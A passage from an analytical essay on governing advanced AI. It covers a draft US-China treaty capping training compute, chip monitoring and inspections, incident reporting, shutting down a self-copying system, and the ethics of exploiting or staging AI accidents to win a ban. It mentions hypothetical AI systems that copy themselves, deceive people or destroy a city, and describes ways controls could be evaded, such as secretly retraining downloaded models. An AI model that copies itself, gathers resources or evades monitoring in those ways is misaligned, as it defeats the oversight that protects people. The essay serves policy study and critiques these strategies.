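The lawyer would rather ban AI systems with named capabilities, such as copying themselves without help, gathering resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. A company might learn that it had broken the law only after creating a dangerous system, and by then someone might have copied the system. Capability tests are therefore more useful as a check on a computing limit than as a replacement for it.

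Some lines of research would have to stop too, because better algorithms make any computing limit less effective. The transformer design behind today's language models, for example, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. The draft treaty restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

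These limits have the vaguest boundaries and are the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. Governments could track that many people, but some 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different kind of AI. American courts might also strike the limits down. US law treats knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even privately, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

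The draft treaty defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, the kind of definition the lawyer criticises. But it also requires officials to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Officials would only have to prove how much computing power the developer used, which is much easier than proving what the Sanders-Casar bill's ban on superintelligence would require.

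### A treaty written in advance

The draft has 15 articles, with notes on the precedents for each. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or add more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing one.
- Training above 10²² operations but within those limits needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
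- Smaller training runs need no permission.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

The main limit is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the main limit. People could keep using those models.

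The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group of chips is little use for training a new leading model. But the same 16 chips would reach the 10²³ limit on retraining in about ten weeks, so someone who had downloaded a powerful model could secretly alter it well beyond what the treaty allows.

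Scher and colleagues also estimate how quickly governments could find and register differently sized groups of chips. The table compares these estimates with the time each group would need for a training run of 10²⁴ operations.

| Size of group, in H100s | Time to reach the limit | When governments could register such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
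| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Governments would find most groups of chips only shortly before the chips could finish a forbidden run, so starting the search a few weeks late could matter. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to register every group above the 16-chip limit, but by these estimates, finding the smallest ones could take until the second year.

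### Checking that others comply

Inspectors would have several ways to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Satellites can find sites with 10,000 or more H100s, because these sites need large power lines and give off a lot of heat.

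Smaller sites are harder to find, and many chips are already missing from official records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers to find such chips. The treaty offers whistleblowers asylum.

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would first have to agree unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The Convention's rule would be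 better for a treaty between rivals with strong incentives to cheat. The draft relies instead on each power's own intelligence services to catch the other.

Governments might not start any of this until after a disaster. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a plan for that case, called "Last-minute Wake-up". In it, world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. They then deal with the immediate emergency, set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips, and ban research into better algorithms.

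Barnett and colleagues rate 35 technical measures that might help halt dangerous AI. They think 15 face no technical obstacle, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Another 12, such as protecting models from theft, need significant work. The remaining eight, including chips that report their location or block forbidden work, do not yet have a working prototype.

A ban would be faster and less disruptive if more of this work were finished before the accident. If inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, the draft treaty requires its owner to switch it off. A government that had not prepared might therefore have to shut down services that millions of people use, instead of stopping only new training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, so engineers would have to start long before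 the accident.

The treaty also depends on existing models being safe to run. If they are not, inspectors would have to check how people use them. Scher and colleagues warn that this is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and suggest working toward it in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then tell each other about large training runs in advance and test inspection methods before agreeing on limits. In September 2026 the two countries announced a channel for AI incidents, which resembles one of these early steps. Each step would be useful even without a ban, so each is easier to propose before an accident.

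### Establishing the cause

After an accident, the company responsible will usually have the best evidence and the strongest reason to hide it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes rules that would give a government agency access to that evidence. Ortega modelled them on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

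Before releasing a leading AI system, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose a serious threat. For example, the company might claim that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the system to find the cause, and order every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

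This definition suits accident leveraging because it covers near-accidents. It also makes it harder for a company to say afterwards that it had always expected some failures, since its earlier claims would be on record. The agency's records would show whether a failure had come back after a repair.

As written, though, Ortega's rules would not have covered the most important accidents of 2026. The rules apply only to publicly released systems, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test inside OpenAI. Ortega notes that companies could also write these cases for systems they use internally, and the accidents of 2026 are a good reason to require them to.

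An agency that orders repairs may be reluctant to find that its own orders failed. American aviation avoids this problem by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration make the rules. The board usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, long before it determines the cause. A similar practice for AI would give lawmakers some reliable facts while the public was still focused on the accident. The investigators would need to publish their main findings, because a secret report to a security agency would do little to build support for a ban.

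### From an emergency halt to a lasting ban

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the American government order the shutdown of a particular dangerous system. Barnett and colleagues explain what this might involve. If the system is in a known data centre, officials can turn the chips off. If it has copied itself elsewhere, they would have to trace it, perhaps through its internet addresses, and stop it from renting more computers or earning money online. If it has spread to huge numbers of personal computers, the possible measures include shutting down parts of the power grid, but Barnett and colleagues are not sure even this would work.

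Shutting down one system leaves companies free to train the next. The draft treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body tighten the limits on training immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, so the United States and China again each have a veto.

An emergency halt can end once the immediate problem is fixed. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. American regulators let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the aircraft's software and pilots had new training. The halt did what it was intended to do, which was to give Boeing time to fix the aircraft. An emergency halt on AI training would probably also be lifted once developers had made fixes, unless the law set a more demanding condition.

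It also matters what happens if politicians do nothing. Suppose a moratorium expires every two years unless lawmakers renew it, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independent of the others. To last 20 years, it has to survive nine renewals, and the chance of that is

0.9⁹ = 0.39, or 39%.

If a moratorium stays in force until lawmakers repeal it, its opponents have to win the votes to end it. Supporters would therefore do better to put the lasting rule in the emergency law. Opponents will see this too, and may demand an expiry date in return for their support.

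The draft treaty has no expiry date, and its limits stay in place unless the whole executive council agrees to relax them. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable.

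No treaty can guarantee that a powerful country will do this. North Korea left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and built them despite sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2019 from a treaty on medium-range missiles that was also meant to last indefinitely.

### Licensing or liability

Cappelen and colleagues think that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability to licensing. Under licensing, a company may release a system only after showing that it is safe enough. Under liability, a company can release a system without permission but has to pay for any damage it causes. They reason that liability is less likely to prevent accidents, so there would be more accidents that could lead to a ban.

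This argument is only about how many accidents happen, but what officials can do afterwards also matters. A licensing authority needs a legal definition of the systems it covers, a list of developers, trained inspectors and the power to refuse permission, and a government that wanted a ban would need all of these too. The draft treaty works as a licensing system for medium-sized training runs, and if the authority refuses every licence above a certain size, the result is a ban.

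Suppose that under liability there is a 50% chance of a suitable accident and a 10% chance that a ban follows one, so the overall chance of a ban is 5%. If licensing cut the chance of an accident to 40%, a ban would be just as likely overall if licensing also raised the chance of one following an accident to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest improvement in readiness could make up for a considerable fall in the chance of an accident. Licensing would also spare people the harm from the accidents it prevented.

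Liability has other weaknesses as a route to a ban. A near-accident may cause no damage to sue over. Lawsuits can take years, and companies may settle them on condition that the evidence stays secret. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, so the difference between the two systems may be smaller than Cappelen and colleagues suppose.

Licensing could still make a ban less likely. Voters may feel that the government has the problem under control, and after an accident officials may make the tests stricter instead of banning development. A company could also defend itself by pointing out that the government had approved its system. However, supporters of a ban need to show that licensing is not enough, and a disaster involving a licensed system would be evidence of that.

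The licence would have to cover training as well as release. A government that examined only finished products would not learn where the chips were or how companies were using them, and it would have had no role in the tests that went wrong in 2026.

Governments can also use both liability and licensing. Barnett and colleagues summarise two plans for preventing superintelligence that do not rely on an accident. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others, includes licences based on computing power, while Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* combines limits on computing power with stricter liability. People can therefore seek a ban without preferring liability to licensing, and for accident leveraging that preference is probably a mistake.

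### Holding the whole industry responsible

Cappelen and colleagues advise holding the whole AI industry responsible. The best reason to do so is that a ban on one company would leave its rivals free to continue. But regulators can apply a rule to every company without blaming them all. In 2019, they grounded the 737 MAX at every airline that flew it, including those with perfect safety records.

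Shared financial responsibility would go further. American nuclear law requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. This gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the owners also set up an organisation to inspect each other's plants.

A similar fund for AI companies would probably help prevent accidents, but it might not help campaigners get a ban. Companies that share the costs of an accident all have an interest in playing it down. At present, a careful company may gain from criticising a careless one, and some AI companies have asked for stricter rules. Campaigners could lose these allies if they blamed all AI companies equally. A careful company would also have less reason to stay careful if it had to pay for its competitors' mistakes.

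Blaming the whole industry is most convincing when the evidence supports it, as it did in 2026, when three rival companies disclosed similar failures. If investigators found that one company had ignored precautions that all its competitors took, opponents of a campaign against the entire industry could easily reply that only that company was at fault. Ortega's approach is more defensible because every relevant company has to act on what investigators learn, whichever company had the accident.

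### Objections to a moratorium

A common objection is that any limit will be arbitrary. A training run just above 10²⁴ operations is hardly more dangerous than one just below, and a large model for designing medicines may be safer than a small one for hacking. Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses, and would let the technical body revise them and make exceptions for safe uses, such as self-driving cars. They set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and a limit that is too high could allow irreversible harm. That reasoning is persuasive if extinction is a real possibility. People who doubt that it is will mostly see a ban that prevents useful systems from being built.

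Critics also expect companies to evade a ban by moving abroad, or governments to cheat on it. The draft would counter this with export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues argue that countries need this threat because a single secret project that succeeded could endanger everyone. The threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between nuclear powers, and a mistaken accusation could start a war over a data centre that was complying with the ban.

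The objection about expiry is that a pause may only store up progress. According to Barnett and colleagues, forecasters in 2025 expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, they would improve ninefold over the same period. A two-year moratorium that stopped only large training runs could therefore end with developers able to use

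10 × 9 = 90 times

as much effective computing power as when it began. The true figure would probably be lower, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. But a sudden jump of even a quarter of that size could be more dangerous than steady progress.

The draft treaty deals with this by restricting research on algorithms and letting the executive council limit chip production. Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler plan that would stop all production of new AI chips. Satellites and electricity records could show whether the factories had closed, so rivals would not have to inspect each other's computers. The plan would prevent the tenfold growth in hardware but leave existing chips in use, so it would work best if governments adopted it early.

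The draft treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a country that abandoned it could also start building superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and their factories might delay such a country by a decade or more. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they think governments could detect a violation and stop it in time.

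Another objection is that a government able to track chips and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. They also propose narrow legal powers and international oversight. Their comparison will convince only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Anyone else will see the surveillance as certain and the danger it prevents as speculative, and an accident would have to change their minds about the danger before they would accept the treaty.

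## Preventing accidents or making use of them: the ethical dispute

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that if many people would accept a strict ban only after an AI disaster, engineers who prevent disasters may also be preventing the ban. This raises the question of whether people who want a ban should still try to prevent every accident they can and, if not, what they may ethically do.

### The Crucial Scenario

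Cappelen and colleagues make the point with a story they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a developer builds an AI system that can destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it from doing so. Because the city survives, nobody halts the development of more capable systems. By 2040 AI companies have built a system that can destroy humanity and get past the safety technology of 2030. Someone releases it, and it destroys humanity.

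Without the safety technology, the first system would have destroyed the city, and the shock might have led to a ban that saved everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues infer that much AI safety research has a "hidden opportunity cost". Doing such research means giving up some chance of a ban, and this loss is hidden because nobody can point to a ban that never happened.

Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that engineers should let accidents happen. Preventing a particular accident spares people the harm and may make almost no difference to the chance of a ban. The downside of prevention, that it could make a ban less likely, depends on how likely accidents are to lead to bans and how much humanity's survival depends on a ban. It has to be weighed against the harm the accident would do and the benefits people would get from AI while a ban was delayed. Cappelen and colleagues think the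 downside is difficult to estimate and do not put a number on it.

The story takes for granted three things that nobody in 2030 could know: that a system able to destroy humanity was ten years away, that safety technology would fail against it, and that losing a city would lead to a lasting ban. It also assumes that safety technology falls behind, but Sterri and Skjelbred point out that preventing small accidents can teach engineers how to prevent catastrophic ones.

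Saving the city would still leave a near-accident, which Cappelen and colleagues think could be enough for a ban. People in 2030 could save the city and then campaign on how close it had come to destruction. Saving it would therefore reduce the chance of a ban only by the difference between the chance after the city's destruction and the chance after a well-publicised rescue. If those chances were 40% and 15%, the reduction would be 25 percentage points instead of 40.

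### Ten thousand lives against eight billion

Simple arithmetic seems to make an overwhelming case for letting some accidents happen. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people, and a ban would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would save an average of

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million lives.

If the accident raises the chance of a ban by q, it saves an average of q × 800 million lives. This equals the 10,000 deaths when

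q = 10,000 / 800 million = 1/80,000.

An accident that raised the chance of a ban by slightly more than 1 in 80,000 would save more lives on average than it took. If the accident killed a million people, it would still have to raise the chance by only 1 in 800. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds.

Nobody can tell whether an accident would raise the chance of a ban by 1 in 80,000 or lower it by the same amount. Panicked governments might hand AI to their armed forces. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* warns that the response may focus on helping society withstand AI attacks instead of preventing them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that catastrophes that make war more likely may also speed up the race between nations to build AGI, though it calls the question "quite unsettled".

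Even a tiny side effect of this kind would matter, because raising the risk of extinction by 1 in 800,000 causes 10,000 deaths on average, as many as the accident itself. Suppose the accident raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point. This lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and saves 8 million lives on average. If the accident also speeds up an arms race and raises the risk by 0.2 points, the net effect is a loss of 8 million lives on average. Whether to save the 10,000 people then depends almost entirely on two small numbers that nobody can measure.

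The same arithmetic would justify letting one person die to raise the chance of a ban by just over 1 in 800 million. Almost anyone who feared AI could persuade themselves that a death would have that much effect. Distrusting a calculation that permits so much on so little evidence is more reasonable than acting on it. Good evidence that a particular accident would raise the chance of a ban by 20 percentage points would be much harder to dismiss, but the history of other technologies gives no reason to expect any.

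Cutting back on safety work would also weaken humanity's other protections. The "cultural plateau fan", who gives a ban a 30% chance, puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 47.88%. If less safety work meant more accidents and raised the chance of a ban to 32%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to

.95 × .68 × .8 × .9 = .4651,

or 46.5%. But this gain would disappear if the lost research also cut the chance that oversight works from 10% to about 7%. If it cut that chance to 5%, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 49.1%.

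### The doomed climber

Cappelen and Hawthorne had already questioned safety work in *AI Safety*, a paper written with another philosopher, Josh Dever. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse.

AI safety measures may make an eventual failure worse. Suppose AI is sure to fail at some point in a way that kills at least 10,000 people. Each safety measure then postpones the first such failure until AI is more powerful and can do more damage. Unlike the Crucial Scenario, this argument does not depend on a ban.

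Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss several replies, including that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, and that the total harm matters more than the size of the first failure. To illustrate the second, they imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. They agree that you clearly should, even though the first successful attack will then be larger.

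They add that the choice becomes "more delicate" if losing the village might help save the town, perhaps because the town would improve its security. Leaving the village to be destroyed would save lives on average if it cut the town's risk by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 6.7 percentage points. Yet most people would be appalled by a police chief who abandoned the village because he guessed that this would cut the town's risk by 7 points.

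The climber example also suggests that safety work might make a ban more likely. A minor early fall may teach the climber nothing, while a terrible fall from higher up might end all climbing for good. Similarly, safety work might prevent small accidents that people would have ignored, until one happens that is large enough to shock everybody. In the Crucial Scenario, safety work makes a ban less likely because the accident it prevents would already have been large enough to shock everybody.

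Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call the idea that one failure could end all climbing "somewhat naive", but admit they cannot refute it. Accident leveraging depends on a more modest version, in which an accident leads to a lasting ban only if people work hard for one.

### Causing, allowing and using an accident

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally permissible to follow a strategy that will "significantly increase the likelihood of serious harm" to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They think accident leveraging requires this extra harm, and that Cappelen and colleagues never justify it. They also consider accident leveraging closer to terrorism than their preferred strategy of making use of job losses.

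But work done after an accident, such as drafting a law in response, doesn't require anyone else to be harmed. The objection applies to campaigners who cut back on prevention beforehand so that more accidents will happen. The comparison with terrorism fits even fewer cases, because terrorists cause the deaths they exploit.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues distinguish two senses of "allowing". In the broad sense, people allow an accident if they do anything less than their utmost to prevent it, so everyone allows accidents all the time. The morally relevant sense, in their view, is narrower and applies mainly when others would ordinarily expect a person to help and the person knows they could have prevented the accident. They write that accident leveraging does not support allowing accidents in this sense, "even if it raises the probability of accidents".

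Philosophers disagree about how much such distinctions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, believe doing harm is no worse than allowing it, while almost all their opponents believe it is worse. If the consequentialists are right, people should be outraged by their own failure to save millions of children from malnutrition, dehydration and measles.

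This makes it awkward to defend letting accidents happen by appealing to both the arithmetic and the distinction between causing and allowing. A consequentialist who accepted the 1 in 80,000 figure would have as much reason to cause an accident as to allow one, apart from side effects such as getting caught. Someone who refuses to cause the accident already accepts that people may not do certain things even to save more lives, and then has to ask whether leaving 10,000 people to die is one of those things. Some philosophers hold that such limits give way when the stakes are high enough, but even they would want better evidence than a guess about how governments will react.

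The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* describes finer distinctions, including one by the philosopher Philippa Foot between starting a harmful sequence of events, sustaining it, enabling it, and failing to prevent it. The table applies her categories to AI accidents.

| What someone does | Closest category | Does accident leveraging call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets an AI system to attack a hospital | Starting | No |
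| Keeps a system running after it has begun to do damage | Sustaining | No |
| Switches off a working safeguard | Enabling | No |
| Is responsible for safety, finds a dangerous fault and keeps quiet | Failing to prevent | No |
| Campaigns for rules that prevent fewer accidents | Enabling or failing to prevent | Perhaps |
| Leaves safety research to draft a ban | Failing to prevent, in the broad sense | Sometimes |
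| Campaigns for a ban after an accident | None | Yes |

The categories are not always easy to apply. In the essay's example, an actor stays home on the night she is supposed to star in a play, and it is hard to say whether she ruined the performance or merely allowed it to be ruined. A safety engineer who quietly stopped checking for faults would be in a similar position, because colleagues would be relying on the checks. Someone who chose to study law instead of engineering would not have let anyone down like this.

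Motives also matter. Two researchers might leave safety work to draft a ban, one because she believes a good draft will save more lives than her research would, the other hoping more accidents will happen once he has gone. Their departures may raise the risk of accidents equally, but only the second researcher wants people to die so that his plan can work. Many philosophers think it is worse to aim at harm as a means to an end than to accept it as a side effect.

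Surgeons may use the organs of a patient who died despite good treatment, but they may not withhold treatment to obtain the organs, even if this would save five other people. Accident leveraging resembles an ordinary transplant as long as its supporters would have prevented the accident if they could.

### Rules that let more accidents happen

Cappelen and colleagues' argument for liability over licensing does not fit their defence well. If campaigners choose liability because it prevents fewer accidents, the extra accidents are their reason for choosing it rather than a side effect. This makes the campaigners much more like the surgeon who withholds treatment.

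Cappelen and colleagues could answer that nobody ordinarily expects a campaigner to support every possible safety law, and that the campaigner does not know of any particular accident the law would prevent. Both points are true, so the campaigner does not allow accidents in their narrow sense of "allow". But that sense seems to leave out something important. A senator who voted against a licensing law because she wanted more people to die in accidents would wrong the victims, even though she could not have known who they would be.

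It may also matter whether the licensing law already exists. The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers whether someone has removed an existing protection and whether that protection would have continued by itself. By these tests, repealing a licensing law looks worse than failing to support a new one. Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing the harm or allowing it.

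Some researchers think enabling harm may need a category of its own. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland explain in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that moral philosophers have normally assumed that doing and allowing cover every case, while psychologists who study judgements about causes treat enabling as a separate idea. If the public also treats it as separate, a campaigner who had helped to weaken a safety law could not expect to escape blame by saying that a company caused the accident.

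The simplest solution is for supporters of accident leveraging to drop the preference for rules that prevent fewer accidents. They could still support liability for other reasons, such as the belief that companies should pay for the damage they cause, and could still prepare a ban and campaign for it after an accident. The strategy would lose very little, and nobody following it would have a reason to want people to die.

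### Whether the public would trust the campaigners

Campaigners also have a practical reason to keep preventing accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who have done nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it convincingly in a campaign for safety. After a disaster, opponents of a ban would look for evidence that campaigners had welcomed the disaster. One leaked email in which a campaigner said the movement needed a few thousand deaths could turn public anger from the AI industry to the movement.

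Campaigners have a much stronger case for a ban after an accident if they had warned about the danger and proposed a safeguard that the company rejected, because their record supports the claim that milder measures have failed. Preventing accidents and using them therefore help each other to some extent, which the Crucial Scenario does not allow for. Even if safety work makes a ban triggered by an accident less likely by making accidents rarer, it may make a ban more likely after each accident that still happens.

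As with licensing, fewer accidents would not necessarily make a ban less likely. If prevention cut the chance of a suitable accident from 50% to 45%, the chance of winning a ban after such an accident would only have to rise from 10% to 11.1% to compensate. These numbers are invented, but a reputation for honest safety work could easily raise the chance by that much.

Sterri and Skjelbred consider a way around the problem of trust when discussing their own proposal to make use of job losses. One group in the movement would push events towards a backlash while another built a coalition to exploit it. They recognize that the plan would undermine itself if the public found out, and they leave open whether anyone could keep it secret. A large movement whose members argue about strategy in public forums probably could not keep it secret.

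A more ordinary division of work needs no secrecy. Some people can test AI systems for faults while others draft laws, and both can sincerely hope that no disaster happens. Hospitals similarly separate the doctors who declare a patient dead from the surgeons who transplant the organs, which reassures patients that nobody treating them gains from their death.

Elmore calls it callous even to hope for a disaster that would make campaigning easier, and thinks such hope distracts people from their mission of preventing one. In her view, a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it means. On this view, campaigners should prepare by persuading people now with existing evidence, which they should be doing even if no accident ever comes. Campaigners who work this way face little conflict between preventing accidents and being ready to use them.

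### Staged accidents

Cappelen and colleagues mention that a faked accident might also lead to a ban. People who wanted a ban would make it look as though an AI system had caused an accident, to convince the public that such systems are dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues list this as a possibility and don't recommend it. A hoax also falls outside their definition of accident leveraging, which covers only accidents and near-accidents.

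A convincing hoax could frighten people without killing anyone, but it would deceive the people whose consent a ban depends on. Supporters of a ban are asking the public to give up potentially enormous benefits, perhaps forever, and to accept intrusive monitoring of chips and researchers. People cannot make that choice properly if the main evidence is false. Even if the organisers believe that the danger is real and that they are only inventing an example of it, other people are entitled to judge the real evidence for themselves.

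The organisers would also have to keep the secret for as long as the ban needed public support. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone exposed the hoax, independent of other years, the chance of keeping it secret for 20 years would be

0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36%.

The secret would almost certainly come out while a ban meant to last for thousands of years was still in force. By then the ban might have other support, but its opponents could say that it had been founded on a lie.

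A ban also needs expert investigators who can find out what an AI system did, and they are the people most likely to discover that an accident was staged. Rival governments would investigate too. If the United States staged an accident and China found out, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the Americans had tried to trick them into giving up the AI race. A fake attack on a power grid would be even more dangerous, because another government might believe it was real and blame a foreign enemy.

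Exposing a fake AI accident could also make people doubt real accidents and genuine warnings. During the First World War, British newspapers published a false story that the Germans were boiling down corpses for fat. The exposure of this and other invented atrocities after the war helped make people sceptical of early reports of Nazi mass murder. Openly demonstrating a dangerous ability in a controlled setting would be less dramatic, but it would give people true information, and there would be no deception to expose.

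### Reforms and larger change

Sterri and Skjelbred compare the choice between preventing harm and leveraging it to the dispute over whether to pursue gradual reforms, which they call perhaps the central question facing social movements. Reforms can improve people's lives soon but may weaken the demand for bigger changes. Their examples include socialists, opponents of animal farming, and civil rights activists who feared that gradual reforms would make their movement lose momentum.

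Historical evidence only partly supports this fear. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced insurance for sick, injured and elderly workers, partly to draw them away from socialism. The Social Democrats' share of the vote nevertheless grew from about 10% in 1884 to about 35% in 1912. But by then much of the party was working for gradual reform in practice, so Bismarck's insurance may have softened the party's aims without reducing its support.

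Limited reforms can also lead to larger ones. British campaigners against slavery concentrated first on the slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery itself in most of the empire. In the United States, Congress passed a weak civil rights law in 1957 and much stronger ones in 1964 and 1965. The early reforms may not have caused the later ones, but they did not prevent them.

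AI differs from these cases in a way that supports Cappelen and colleagues' argument. A worker who received sickness pay in 1890 gained something even if socialism never came. If AI safety measures only postpone human extinction from 2030 to 2040, most of their benefit is lost. A reform that delays a necessary ban could therefore do far more damage than one that delays a change of economic system.

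However, workers who turned down a reform to keep up the pressure for a larger one would suffer many of the consequences themselves, and they could debate the decision and vote on it. The people in the Crucial Scenario's city would have no say, because a few researchers would decide, probably in secret, that other people should die for a ban that might never happen.

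## Routes to a ban that do not depend on an accident

People who lose their jobs to AI can organise, strike and vote for limits on it. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore want to win a ban through the anger that rapid automation would cause. Other campaigners think the evidence of danger is already strong enough to persuade people, and that nobody should wait for accidents or unemployment.

### The argument from lost jobs

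Sterri and Skjelbred expect AI to take over tasks in many industries. Economists disagree about the long-run effect on wages and employment, but a fast change would hurt people even if new jobs eventually appeared, because workers need time to find those jobs and often have to retrain first. Some may not try, because they expect AI to take the next job too. Sterri and Skjelbred call this "anticipatory helplessness".

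They expect rapid job losses to make people angry enough to demand limits on AI. They consider such losses, or at least well-founded fear of them, more likely than an accident of exactly the right size. Job losses are also harder to dismiss as a glitch, because customers buy these systems to replace workers, whereas a company can promise to repair a system that has killed someone.

Unemployment would also draw support from people who take no interest in AI safety. Unions are the obvious allies, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join if AI threatened them too. Sterri and Skjelbred think labour movements could coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety campaigners can. Workers in countries that automation had not yet reached might join because they could see it coming. If governments then froze AI to protect jobs, they would also protect humanity from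 extremely powerful AI.

All this depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, new ones replace some of them, and governments can calm people with small concessions. Workers may also blame themselves for not having learned the right skills, and never see that they share a grievance.

### Speeding up automation

Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that, in the short run, people who want a ban might do well to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income. They write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

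They admit that this could go badly wrong. If many highly educated people lost their jobs, more of them might be willing to use AI for mass violence. Economic turmoil could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international cooperation on a ban less likely. It could also increase tension between states, raising the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. But they think businesses have adopted AI so slowly that campaigners could favour acceleration for a considerable time before unrest became too dangerous.

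Slowing automation might be a safer plan, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue that few people would join a coalition for this before AI clearly threatened their jobs. They also warn that a ban on using AI would leave companies free to keep developing it. When the ban ended, the sudden release of much stronger systems would be more dangerous and destroy more jobs than a gradual release. This is a good argument against banning only the use of AI, but a weaker one against labour protections, which a government could combine with limits on training new models.

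Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their strategy is ethically dubious, but they think allowing job losses is less wrong than allowing accidents. People generally accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives proper notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run.

That defence fits their plan badly. Campaigners would speed up automation in order to stop AI development, and so give up many of the long-run benefits that are supposed to justify the workers' losses. Their plan also works only if the workers suffer, whereas a firm that automates to save money doesn't need its former employees to suffer. Campaigners could avoid the problem by using only job losses that happen anyway, just as supporters of accident leveraging can use accidents they tried to prevent.

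### Whether labour unrest has stopped machines before

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. They think unrest usually only delays automation. The best-known case is the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death the next year, and the industry continued to mechanise.

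The one success Sterri and Skjelbred mention is New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol, which is still in force and which they say grew out of worries about automation. The state passed the law in 1949, citing fire safety. Station owners had lobbied for it after a competitor began selling cheaper petrol from self-service pumps. This gives some support to Sterri and Skjelbred's hope that small businesses would help, but the law burdens drivers very little. Oregon dropped a similar law from 1951 in 2023.

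Workers tend to ask for protection for their own jobs. In 2023, for example, striking Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI in writing scripts, but their agreement did not restrict what AI companies could develop.

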